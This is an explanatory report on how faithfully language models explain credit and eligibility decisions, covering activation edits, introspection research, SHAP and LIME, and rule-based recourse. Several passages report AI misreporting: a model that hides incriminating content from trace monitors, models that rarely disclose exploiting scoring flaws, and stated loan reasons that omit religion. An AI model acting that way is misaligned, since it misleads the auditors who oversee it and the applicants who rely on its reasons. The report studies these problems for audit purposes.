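For instance, if activations averaged 1 along the race direction for White candidates and 3 for Black candidates, every activation would be set to 2 along that direction. The researchers did this for every piece of text at every layer.

After the edit, bias in the four open-weight models was always below 2.5 points and typically below 1. Before the edit, Mistral Small 24B had shown a bias of 11 points with Meta's details. The edit lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The edit also worked when the clue to race was membership of an alumni group from a historically Black college. The race direction came from entirely different data, which suggests that the models had inferred race from the college and used it.

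Editing a model's activations gives better evidence of a hidden cause than reading its written reasoning does, but the researchers edited open-weight models and read the reasoning of closed ones. Like a simple counterfactual test, the edit can only test an attribute that someone has thought of in advance.

### What a model can report about itself

If a bank asks its agent whether the ZIP code mattered, the answer may be unreliable. Research from 2026 suggests that a model can put only a small part of its own computation into words.

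Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, went looking for that part in Anthropic's Claude models. For each word in the vocabulary, they estimated which change in the activations would make the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later. They calculated how a small change at one layer affects the network's final activations h, and averaged this over a thousand prompts:

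J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

Combining J with the model's usual step from final activations to words gives one direction per word. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be formed by combining a small number of these directions. At any moment, the J-space holds at most a few dozen concepts and accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, according to *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work for general readers.

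The researchers then split the model's representation of a concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the representation's variance. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. When the researchers swapped the inside part for that of a different sport, the new sport was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the outside part.

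Computation outside the J-space can still affect what a model does. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then identified the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model was still using the fact that the text was Spanish, even though it reported that the text was French.

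If a neighbourhood's reputation affected a loan decision in a similar way, the agent might leave it out of its stated reasons even without being trained to conceal it. This is speculation, because the experiments didn't involve loans and the method mostly finds concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary.

Other researchers test self-reports through *concept injection*, in which they add the activation pattern for a concept and ask the model what it notices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, concludes from such tests that models can sometimes answer questions about their internal states accurately, but that their apparent introspection is often an illusion. Gurnee and colleagues injected patterns such as "lightning" into the J-space, and Claude named the concept in most trials. However, they had written the opening of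 Claude's answer, which claimed to have detected a thought, so the test measured whether Claude could name the concept, not whether it would notice one unprompted.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, consider Lindsey's conclusion too strong because a model that merely reacts to the injected concept could give the same reports as one that monitors its own state. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tries to distinguish the two cases. It requires a report to depend causally on the state it describes, and to come from a representation of that state rather than from translating the disturbance directly into words. The study finds indirect evidence that models process information about a disturbance before they report it.

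Evidence from outside injection experiments is also mixed, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. In one study, researchers trained a model to predict its own behaviour, and it seemed to have information that an outside observer of that behaviour lacked. But in another study, models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. None of this evidence justifies accepting an agent's assurance that it ignored the ZIP code.

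Training might make models' justifications more faithful. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) and *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) both cite recent attempts, including one to train models to report behaviours they have learned and another to teach small models to introspect. But it is hard to know which reports to reward. Researchers know the right answer when they planted the behaviour themselves, but nobody knows it for an ordinary loan refusal until someone has run counterfactual tests.

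Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new concepts from its J-space largely undid the improvement. In principle, a bank could also use similar training to close the gap between justification and computation, by making the model's decisions fit the reasons the bank wants to see. The bank would still have to test whether the ZIP code affected those decisions.

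### When the written steps do part of the work

There is a good argument for taking some reasoning traces more seriously. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can chain only a limited number of steps in one pass. To go further, it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in. If the rest of the calculation depends on a figure that exists only in the trace, the trace is part of how the model reaches its answer and must contain at least some of the relevant information.

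Karvonen and Marks argue that models can easily invent neutral reasons for rejecting a résumé, but that the trace may be a better guide on problems a model can't solve without working through them. Gurnee and colleagues provide some support for this. When they deleted the most active J-space contents from Sonnet 4.5, its accuracy on questions that require several silent steps fell to near zero. On school maths problems, the model did much better after the deletion if it could write out its working than if it had to answer directly. The researchers interpret this to mean that the written steps held what the model would otherwise have had to carry internally.

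Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, found a related effect in one of two much smaller models. They copied a few features from a run with written reasoning into a run without it. This made the answer significantly more likely in the model with 2.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but had no reliable effect in the one with 70 million.

A routine loan decision is only partly a task of this kind. Calder Joinery's agent has to find the cash flow, divide it by the debt payments, count the overdrafts and compare the results with clause 4.2. If it does this in the trace, an error there will probably affect the recommendation, but an auditor can check these steps from the documents and the log anyway. The agent also has to decide whether the pledged machine justifies an exception. It can probably do that in a single pass, as models do when they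 answer yes or no to a résumé, and then write an argument to match. The trace would then be least informative about the exception, which is where the auditor needs it most.

The J-space experiments give another reason to suspect this. The deletions that ruined multi-step reasoning hardly affected sentiment classification or answers to multiple-choice questions. If approving a loan is more like classification than like a maths problem, the model may not need the representations it can readily report to make the decision.

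A bank can test whether an agent's decisions depend on its written reasoning by running a batch of old applications with and without that reasoning and comparing the decisions. *Does Explicit Reasoning Help in Finance?* compares the same two conditions on three kinds of financial text task, including classifying news headlines. If few decisions change, the agent doesn't need the written reasoning, although the reasoning may still influence the decision when it is present. For example, models can screen résumés without written reasoning, but adding it removed a racial gap in one of Karvonen and Marks's settings. A more direct test is to alter one figure in the written reasoning, let the agent continue from that point and see whether its decision follows the altered figure.

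### Traces that reveal less

Results like these may not carry over when the bank switches to a newer model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its trace is less useful for detecting what it is doing. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its trace and less likely to include incriminating information. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes monitorability as significantly lower "across most output token lengths", so shorter traces alone don't seem to explain the drop.

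OpenAI bases these findings largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and that it has seen no evidence of Astra hiding its reasoning in ordinary-looking text. From this it infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that require little reasoning. That is less reassuring for a bank than for a software company, since the discretionary part of a loan decision may require little reasoning. But catching sabotage is different from listing the grounds for a refusal, so Astra's loan justifications may be no less complete than Sol's.

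Network design could matter too. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly before producing text. The experts it cites feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until no one could read a model's reasoning steps, though they didn't claim that it necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. The case for trusting traces on hard problems rests on the limited number of steps a model can do in a single pass, so it weakens as models can do more steps without writing them out.

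### Explanations built from internal features

A firm could also build an explanation from the model's activations instead of using the model's own account. *Sparse Reasoning Chains* proposes a way to do this for financial risk assessments. A tool called a sparse autoencoder extracts concepts from the activations, and a language model then combines these concepts into a narrative that refers to evidence in the source text.

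An autoencoder learns to turn an activation x into a list of feature values z, and to rebuild the activation from that list as accurately as possible. As *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) explains, the sparse version adds a penalty that drives most of the values to zero. In a common form, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the feature values (ignoring their signs), and λ determines how strongly the penalty counts. With only a few features active at a time, a person or another model can inspect the passages that activate each one and give it a label. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), which applies the technique to Google's Gemma models, lists a feature whose label describes credit or financial risk.

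*Sparse Reasoning Chains* tests its method on a large collection of earnings calls. The abstract describes the resulting explanations as more faithful than the model's own and more coherent than explanations made directly from internal features, but gives no figures. An improvement in faithfulness is plausible, since the concepts come from the model's activations rather than from what it would produce as a good explanation. Anyone who wants to rely on the method would need to know how large the improvement is and what counted as faithful.

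An active "credit risk" feature is evidence that the model detected something about credit risk, but it doesn't establish that the risk influenced the assessment. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), a study of AI tools for financial research, measured 24 risk features in documents with and without a relevant risk. In texts of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the features were about 60 times as active at the passage describing the risk as they were in neutral documents. In texts of 128,000 tokens, they were about 30 times as active. At the point where the model produced its decision, their activity was no different from that in neutral documents at any length, even when the risk did change the model's behaviour. An explanation based on these features could therefore cite a risk that had no effect if it used their activity at the passage, or omit a risk that mattered if it used their activity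 at the decision point.

The features also miss part of what is in the activations. In that study, they accounted for 65 to 78% of the variance, so an unlabelled influence could remain in the other 22 to 35%. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) identifies another problem in its subtitle, "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility". An auditor who trains a second autoencoder on the same model may get different features, and so a different explanation of the same refusal.

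An auditor who wants to establish that a feature mattered has to change it and rerun the case, as Lindsey and colleagues did with their sums. For example, the auditor could suppress the "credit risk" feature and check whether the assessment improves. The auditor would also have to compare the narrative with the list of features, just as with a narrative about a credit score. Both checks require access to the activations, which a bank has if it runs an open-weight model on its own computers. A bank that rents a closed model usually gets only text.

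## Can a language model explain a credit score?

A bank that wants written reasons for its credit decisions can have a conventional scoring model assess the applicant and a language model put the result into words, or it can have the language model make the credit judgement and explain it. Financial institutions are experimenting with using language models to explain the output of models they already use, according to *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026).

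With a conventional scoring model, software can calculate how much each input contributed to the score, so the language model has specific figures to report. It may still misreport those figures, or the figures themselves may be misleading.

### How Shapley values divide up a score

The most common attributions are Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Suppose a model predicts the probability that an applicant will default. It predicts 0.10 given neither the applicant's income nor debt, 0.20 given income alone, 0.30 given debt alone, and 0.60 given both. The two facts together raise the prediction by 0.50, and Shapley values split that amount between them.

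How much each fact adds depends on which one comes first, so the method tries every order and takes the average:

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Debt, then income | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The Shapley values are 0.20 for income and 0.30 for debt, which add up to 0.50. For any number of features, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

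where S contains the features that come before i in a given order, and v(S) is the prediction from those features alone.

A Shapley value doesn't predict what would happen if the applicant changed something. Without the applicant's low income, the prediction in the example falls from 0.60 to 0.30. An applicant who wants to know what a better income would achieve needs that 0.30 drop, but the Shapley value for low income is only 0.20. The two differ because low income and high debt together add 0.20 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the method assigns half of that extra 0.20 to each.

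Shapley values also describe the model rather than borrowers. If a scoring model penalises something that has no bearing on repayment, the values will show the penalty but not that it is a mistake.

### What the numbers leave out

Most models can't produce a score with the income missing, so "without income" usually means with a different income substituted. The source of that substitute is called the baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse an explanation. Suppose a scoring model assesses Calder Joinery, a workshop whose cash flow covers its debt payments 1.10 times. That coverage is a point in its favour if the baseline is the average applicant, with coverage of 1.05, but a reason for refusal if the baseline is the average approved applicant, with 1.60.

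*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a procedure by Nair and colleagues that uses an approved profile as the baseline. It groups related features into factors that a lender could name to an applicant, such as credit history, then divides the gap between the applicant's score and the approved profile's score among them. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons in the notice. This suits a refusal, since the applicant wants to know what separated the application from a successful one. But several baselines are defensible, and a bank could pick the one that gives the most flattering explanation.

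Correlated features cause other problems. LendingClub, a US lending platform, gave each loan a grade from A to G, a finer sub-grade and an interest rate. To calculate Shapley values, software may combine the best sub-grade with an interest rate of 25%, although no such loan exists. The model was not trained on any such loans, so its scores for them are partly arbitrary, but they still enter the average. Correlated features can also divide the contribution of a single piece of information. If a bank stores a credit score in two columns and the model uses both, each column may get half the contribution, which may be too little for either to make the list of reasons.

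The calculation also grows quickly. 
With 21 features, each applicant requires 2²¹ combinations, or about 2.1 million. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a set of methods that make Shapley values practical to compute. Its version for models made of decision trees is efficient, which is one reason *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), a paper on finding money-laundering accounts, calls SHAP the de facto standard. For other models, SHAP often tries only a sample of the possible orders, so it gives an estimate.

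LIME, an alternative method, makes many altered versions of an application and records the model's score for each. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original, and uses the formula's coefficients as attributions. Because the alterations are random, two runs on the same applicant can rank the features differently.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* compared SHAP and LIME on a credit model with 17 inputs. The two methods' lists of the ten most important inputs had eight in common, but two random lists would share about six. The order matched only loosely. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.43, too weak to rule out chance (p = 0.18). A bank that switched methods could give applicants a different main reason for the same score.

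Neither SHAP nor LIME is reliably faithful to the model it explains. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) checked how well their feature rankings matched the models' sensitivity to each feature. Both methods failed in 6% of cases on house prices. On wine quality, SHAP failed in 26% and LIME in 20%, which the paper attributes to the eleven correlated chemical features in the wine data. Two datasets aren't enough to show that correlation was the cause, but credit data also has many correlated features.

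### Putting the numbers into words

Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested whether language models preserve a ranking they are given. They used 39,239 LendingClub loans from 2007 to 2011, with 24 features each, and trained two scoring models: logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. For 500 loans, they ranked the features by contribution to each model's score and gave the rankings to GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

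All but one of the 3,000 responses reproduced the ranking perfectly, and the exception contained a wrong feature name. But the prompt told the models to copy the names in order and forbade them to write any prose. Ordinary software can copy a list, so the result is weak evidence of how a model performs when it has to write an explanation. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that it shows the models followed the format, not that they understood the scoring model. They suggest giving a language model both the applicant's data and a deliberately shuffled ranking, to see whether it follows the ranking or its own assumptions about what matters.

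*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) comes close to that test. It gave language models SHAP values and had them describe individual decisions in prose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate on the order of the features and on whether each one helped or hurt. Two small models correctly stated whether a feature helped or hurt only 71 to 76% of the time.

In 86% of the cases with a wrong direction, the narrative presented a fact that had counted in the applicant's favour as a reason for the adverse decision. The models did worst on German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants. Three facts in it sound bad but counted in the applicant's favour: having no checking account, having no or unknown savings, and having a credit history labelled "critical". These three accounted for 43% of the wrong directions in that dataset. GPT-4o mini seemed to rank checking-account status first regardless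 of its SHAP value. The paper concludes that the models sometimes followed their expectations instead of the numbers, and sometimes distorted the facts to fit the refusal.

An applicant who reads such a narrative might open a checking account and lower their score. The errors also affect groups differently, because the facts that trigger them are more common in some groups. Readers have little reason to suspect a mistake, since the mistaken version sounds like common sense. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* cites a survey in which over 90% of non-experts found narratives written from SHAP values convincing.

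In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Microsoft's Phi-2 was given the four main drivers of a credit score and the direction of each. In one audited case, it described three of the four as raising the risk when the attributions showed them lowering it. One case from a model with only 2.7 billion parameters is weak evidence about larger models, but it does show that giving a model the right numbers doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation.

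A bank can catch most of these errors because it has the correct values on file. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses a language model to extract the rank, direction and value that the finished narrative gives for each feature. The system compares these with the SHAP table, and another model turns any mismatch into instructions for a correction. The extraction step is the weak point, because a model that misreads the narrative may report a false error or miss a real one. A bank that needs only three short reasons could avoid this problem by having software select prewritten sentences.

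### Guessing another model's reasons

Geng and colleagues also withheld the rankings. The language models saw the application and the predicted probability of default, and had to name the four features that contributed most. The table gives the average number they got right, calculated from the paper's counts. Choosing four of the 24 features at random would get 0.7 right on average.

| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
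|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Without examples, the models did about as well as random guessing, and in three of the six cases clearly worse. A model scores below chance only if it keeps choosing the wrong features, presumably because it picks those that usually matter in lending while the scoring model relies on others.

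The comparison is a little unfair to the language models. The data contains both a highest and a lowest credit score, which differ by exactly four points in all five applications the paper prints. They are effectively one fact, but they take up two of the four places in a ranking the paper prints. A sensible analyst would name the credit score only once and lose a point in the comparison for it.

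In the condition with examples, the prompt included two other applicants and the correct features for each. The examples helped most with logistic regression, but the language models may have just copied feature names from them. The ranking just mentioned has the same top four features as one of the logistic-regression examples, so copying that example's list would have earned full marks.

Poor results are unsurprising in this condition because the language model has no access to the scoring model. They matter because the output looks like an explanation anyway. If a bank's software passes along an application and a score but fails to attach the attributions, the language model will still list plausible reasons, and roughly three out of four may be wrong.

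### When the language model makes the judgement

A language model that assesses the applicant itself at least has access to its own computation, although the experiments on models' internals suggest that it can report only a small part of that computation. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) compared three small language models with LightGBM, a conventional model that combines decision trees. The dataset contained about 396,000 LendingClub loans with 21 features each. LightGBM trained on 80% of the loans, while Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B estimated the chance of repayment from the application alone.

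The conventional model, LightGBM, was better at the task than the three language models. Given one repaid loan and one that ended in default, it would rate the repaid loan higher 73% of the time, compared with 67% for Gemma, 65% for Llama, 61% for Qwen and 50% for random guessing.

To find out what the language models relied on, the researchers applied SHAP to 250 loans. They used four random orders of the features and five typical applicants as the baseline, which they estimate required about 440 model calls per loan. LightGBM relied most on the loan's sub-grade, and all three language models relied most on its grade, which is nearly the same information. These grades are LendingClub's own risk assessment, so an explanation that cites them repeats that assessment without giving the reasons for it.

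To get the self-explanations, the researchers named one feature at a time and asked the models whether it would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all. The prompt didn't describe an applicant, so the answers are general assessments of each feature and may not give the reason for any particular decision. The models also wrote a short explanation with each estimate, but the reported comparison uses the general answers.

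The abstract's claim that self-explanations "often fail to align" with SHAP is stronger than the evidence the paper describes in detail. That evidence covers two features in three models, and five of the six answers fit the SHAP values. The exception is Gemma's answer that a high debt-to-income ratio is bad for repayment. The model's SHAP values at high ratios suggested that the ratio raised its repayment estimate.

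A follow-up by much of the same team provides better evidence. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, counted how often a model's answer matched the direction that SHAP gave, on loans and two other financial tasks. There were three possible answers, so guessing would be right a third of the time. When the prompt also asked for a brief reason, the loan results were:

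| Model | Matches out of 12 loan features | Average over three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 | 57% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7 | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3 | 29% |

With only 12 features, a model that guessed would get seven or more right about 7% of the time, so the loan results alone can't establish that Llama or Mistral did better than chance. But someone who understood a model's decisions should get most of the important features right, and the mismatches continued even among the top three. The researchers suspect that the models answered from their associations with feature names such as "profit" or "liabilities", and suggest replacing the names with neutral labels. All of these models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about the models a bank would use today.

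Training might work better than prompting. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) describes LEXMA, a language model tuned to decide on mortgages and explain its decisions. Its accuracy was close to XGBoost's, and both underwriters and prospective borrowers preferred its explanations to those of an untuned model. Both groups rated qualities such as clarity and trust, so their ratings are evidence that the explanations are plausible, but not that they are faithful.

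### What disagreement with SHAP can mean

It is tempting to treat SHAP as the answer key and every mismatch as a false statement. For Gemma's debt-to-income ratio, there are at least four possible explanations:

- Gemma's general answer was wrong about its own decisions.
- The answer was right about most loans, but high ratios in the sample came with other features that changed their effect.
- Gemma reacted strangely to the unrealistic combinations of features that SHAP created.
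- Four random orders were too few for a stable estimate.

Only the first clearly counts against the explanation. The follow-up's method adds another source of false alarms because it labels a feature neutral if its values barely correlate with its SHAP values. A feature that hurts applicants at both extremes could therefore be labeled neutral even if it matters a lot.

A mismatch is still a useful warning, because SHAP measures how the model responds to changes in its input, while a self-explanation may not be based on any measurement. An auditor can follow up with a counterfactual test, which for Gemma means taking loans with high debt-to-income ratios, lowering only that ratio to a realistic value, and comparing the estimates before and after. If the model is set to always give the same output for the same input, this takes two calls per loan instead of 440. If the estimates go up, Gemma's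 statement was right for those loans and the SHAP result was misleading.

Agreement with SHAP should also be treated with caution, because anyone who knows a little about lending could guess that heavy debt makes repayment less likely, and that guess would match the SHAP values of most sensible credit models. Matches on surprising features, like the checking accounts in the German data, would be more convincing.

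Comparisons with LightGBM are even weaker evidence. In LightGBM, a higher interest rate went with a higher predicted chance of repayment, while in all three language models it went with a lower one. LightGBM's odd result may come from the overlap between interest rates and sub-grades. Once the sub-grade accounts for most of the risk, the interest rate's remaining effect can be positive or negative. In any case, a language model can weigh features differently from LightGBM and still describe its own decisions accurately.

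### Are all current methods inadequate?

*Position*, a paper by Guo, Wu and Yiu for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that current explanation methods cannot meet the requirements for financial systems built on language models. It examines six regulatory frameworks, including those of the EU, the US and the UK, and concludes that each kind of explanation is inadequate, because exact SHAP takes too much computation, LIME is unstable, and a model's written reasoning is unfaithful. It describes the current situation as "regulatory compliance theater" and calls for either fundamental advances or limits on how firms use these models.

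Their point about SHAP is true, but it applies only to exact calculations with many features. The number of combinations doubles with every feature, so an exact calculation is impossible if each token of a long application counts as a feature. But a bank can treat a whole field, such as annual income, as one feature and estimate the values from a sample, as AlMarri and colleagues did. *Shapley in Context* (2026) also calculated Shapley values for financial text through a language-model provider's interface. The rankings were very stable when the contributions were well separated, and shifted slightly when they were close together. Shapley values can therefore be calculated in practice, though stable rankings can still be unfaithful.

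SHAP would be harder to apply to Calder Joinery's agent. Each of the 440 calls would be a complete run in which the agent opens documents and uses tools, and somebody would have to decide what counts as a feature in six months of bank statements. The cost of these runs could make SHAP impractical even with sampling.

LIME's instability is a real weakness, but a bank can reduce it with more samples, and it doesn't affect banks that use something else.

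On written reasoning, Guo and colleagues rely partly on a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, but the newer models that Young tested acknowledged planted hints far more often. Guo and colleagues also cite a finding that models that had learned to exploit scoring flaws disclosed this less than 2% of the time. Neither result is a good guide to loan decisions today. But Guo and colleagues' main point doesn't depend on them, since Arcuschin and colleagues found loan decisions that shifted with an applicant's religion while the stated reasons rarely mentioned it.

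The paper also seems to overstate how many people the problem affects. It cites the 72% of UK financial firms that use AI and the $5 trillion of outstanding US consumer credit. Judging by the Bank of England's survey, few of those firms are likely to let a language model decide on loans. Where a conventional model sets the score, SHAP can explain decision trees quickly.

Even if SHAP, LIME and written reasoning all proved inadequate, a bank could still change one fact at a time and rerun the case. That could be enough if the law requires only accurate main reasons, but not if it requires a full account of the computation. The conclusion that current methods "cannot" satisfy the requirements therefore depends on the stricter reading.

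No one seems to have published a reply to Guo and colleagues so far, but they consider six counterarguments themselves, including outcome-based regulation and hybrid architectures. Under outcome-based regulation, a supervisor would judge a lender by its results, such as refusal rates for different groups, and focus less on individual explanations. This could uncover discrimination that the stated reasons don't mention, but it wouldn't tell rejected applicants what to fix. In a white paper on credit scoring from the SAFE research institute in Frankfurt, Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) suggest treating explanations as a public good and creating an intermediary.

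The stronger counterargument is that a bank can use a hybrid system, in which a conventional model makes the decision and a language model only writes up the attributions. The bank then doesn't have to explain the language model's judgement, and it can check the text against the table of attributions. This works as long as the scoring model's inputs are plain facts. But if a language model reads Calder Joinery's business plan and rates its management as "weak", and the scoring model uses that rating, SHAP can only calculate how much the rating contributed to the refusal. The reasons for the rating are still text that a language model wrote.

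## If the decision follows explicit rules, can its explanation be checked exactly?

A bank can avoid some of these difficulties by writing its lending criteria as explicit rules and having ordinary software apply them. Anyone with the rules can then work out what the decision would have been for any other application. An auditor can determine definitively whether Calder Joinery's ZIP code mattered by changing it and running the rules once. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the same inputs and rules always give the same decision, so an auditor can reconstruct the decision from them alone, provided the bank logged the inputs at the time.

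The auditor can also compare any explanation of the decision with the rules. This is useful because companies increasingly have language models write these explanations from the rule text and the application, and a model can leave out something important even when everything it writes is true.

### A true reason that doesn't help

Suppose a family applies for public housing in the US. Its income is low enough, but its net assets exceed the $100,000 limit and it owns a home it could live in. Under the rules of the Department of Housing and Urban Development, either fact alone disqualifies the family. In an example from *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026), Google's Gemma 4 12B read the rules and the application, explained that the family's assets were over the limit, and cited the correct regulation. But if the family brings its assets below $100,000 and applies again, it will still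 be refused because of the home.

The explanation is faithful to the rules because the asset limit did apply, and a reviewer who checks it against the file will find nothing wrong. But it is also incomplete, and the family loses time and perhaps money as a result.

Arunkumar's standard prompt asked for two to four sentences for an audit log, not for advice to applicants, but an incomplete log entry can mislead an auditor too. Suppose the auditor discovers that the agency overstated the family's assets. If the log gives only the asset limit as the reason for refusal, the refusal looks like a mistake, although the home alone was enough to require it.

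### Which facts an explanation has to mention

Arunkumar calls the missing property recourse validity. An explanation has it if changing only the facts it cites could turn the refusal into an approval of the same request. For instance, a student who wants a Pell grant gets no recourse from learning that a different kind of aid is available.

In symbols, let x be the application, D(x) the decision, and Δ the set of facts that the explanation cites, leaving out those that define the request. For an explanation e,

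RV(e) = 1 if some application y, identical to x except in the facts in Δ, has D(y) = ALLOW

and RV(e) = 0 otherwise.

Whether this holds depends on the reasons for the refusal. A reason here is a set of facts that guarantees a refusal whatever the other facts are, and that contains no smaller set which would do the same. Suppose Calder Joinery's bank had just two rules, which apply to loans of more than $100,000. One requires cash flow to cover debt payments at least 1.25 times, and the other requires 24 months in business. Calder Joinery wants $120,000, has coverage of 1.10 and has been in business for 22 months. There are two reasons for refusing it:

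- the loan amount and the coverage;
- the loan amount and the time in business.

If the owner is willing to borrow less, an explanation that cites the loan amount is enough, because a request for $100,000 avoids both rules. But if the machine costs $120,000 and the owner needs to borrow the full price, the amount is a fixed part of the request.

| Facts the explanation cites | Owner can borrow less | Owner needs $120,000 |
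|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Still a refusal | Still a refusal |
| Loan amount and coverage | Approval possible | Still a refusal |
| Coverage and time in business | Approval possible | Approval possible |

An explanation gives recourse if and only if Δ contains at least one fact from every reason, not counting the facts that define the request. If Δ misses a reason, all the facts in that reason stay unchanged and are enough for a refusal. Conversely, if no change to Δ leads to an approval, the unchanged facts must be enough for a refusal, so they contain a reason that Δ misses. In mathematics, a set that overlaps every set in a collection is called a hitting set.

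When two reasons share no changeable fact, an explanation that gives only one of them always fails. An auditor can see this from the rules before a language model writes the explanation.

Arunkumar turned seven rule systems into software. Three cover US food assistance, public housing and federal student aid. The other four decide whether users may access documents or code, or whether a company's servers should accept a piece of software. Each system is small enough for a computer to check every possible application. In six of the seven, in at least 95% of refusals with two or more independent reasons, resolving any one reason alone would not reverse the decision. The exception is a set of access rules for code repositories, where all the reasons involve the user's role, so a change of role removes them all.

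These percentages don't apply to real applicants, because the calculation gives every combination of facts equal weight. Only 12 of the 2,304 combinations in the housing rules qualify for admission, and nearly all the rest have several reasons for refusal. Real applicants presumably have fewer reasons for refusal, but the paper doesn't estimate how many. The software also treats the facts as independent, although a family that sells its home will have the proceeds as assets.

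### What 20 models wrote

Arunkumar collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models. Some prompts left out the rules, but the results below come from prompts that contained the rules, the application and the decision. Another language model listed the facts each explanation gave as reasons, and software checked whether changing those facts could reverse the decision. Arunkumar also listed the facts by hand for 200 explanations, and the verdict was the same for 95% of them.

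The table shows results for some of the models on refusals with several reasons.

| Model | States a true reason | Gives recourse | Gives recourse when asked for every rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 88% | 23% | 84% |
| Qwen3 14B | 92% | 40% | 79% |
| Phi-4 14B | 93% | 57% | 72% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80% | 97% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89% | 96% | 98% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 99% | 99% |

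Some models' explanations provide recourse more often than they contain a true reason, because recourse requires only one fact from each reason, while a reason may consist of several facts.

The strongest models do well overall, but less well on complicated cases. When a refusal had four or more independent reasons, the five closed models gave recourse in an average of 84% of cases, and the 11 smallest models in only 12%. These figures come from just 34 refusals. Longer reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 76% to 93% on these refusals, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 76% to 78%. Over the whole set, reasoning helped weaker models more, and four open-weight models, including Qwen3 14B, rose from 40–77% to 89–99%.

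A bank can get much of this improvement by adding one sentence that tells the model to name every rule behind the refusal. This helped all 14 open-weight models that had started below 90%. Their explanations became longer, and in most of the small models a larger share of the cited facts were irrelevant to the refusal. Telling the model to state exactly what the person would need to change made almost no difference in the three small models Arunkumar tried.

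Recourse validity is also a generous standard, because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would lead to approval, even if it recommends a different change. Arunkumar therefore used software to apply exactly the changes that explanations recommended. Thirteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, wrote explanations addressed to the applicant. Following them led to approval in 8 to 56% of cases, depending on the model, although 37 to 95% of the same explanations counted as giving recourse. An explanation that names a problem without proposing a specific change fails this stricter test. No advice would work for some applicants, because they were refused for something they can't change, such as citizenship. Arunkumar didn't measure whether models tell these applicants so.

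### Why checking for truth misses the problem

A company might try to catch bad explanations by checking whether the stated reasons are true. Arunkumar measured how well this check works using AUROC, the probability that the check scores a random explanation that gives recourse above a random one that doesn't. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect check gets 1.

When a refusal had only one reason, checking whether the small models had stated a true reason scored 0.93, because stating that reason is also what gives recourse. When there were several reasons, the same check scored 0.49 across all 20 models, no better than guessing, because both good and bad explanations mostly state a true reason. Counting how many of the reasons an explanation covers does help separate them.

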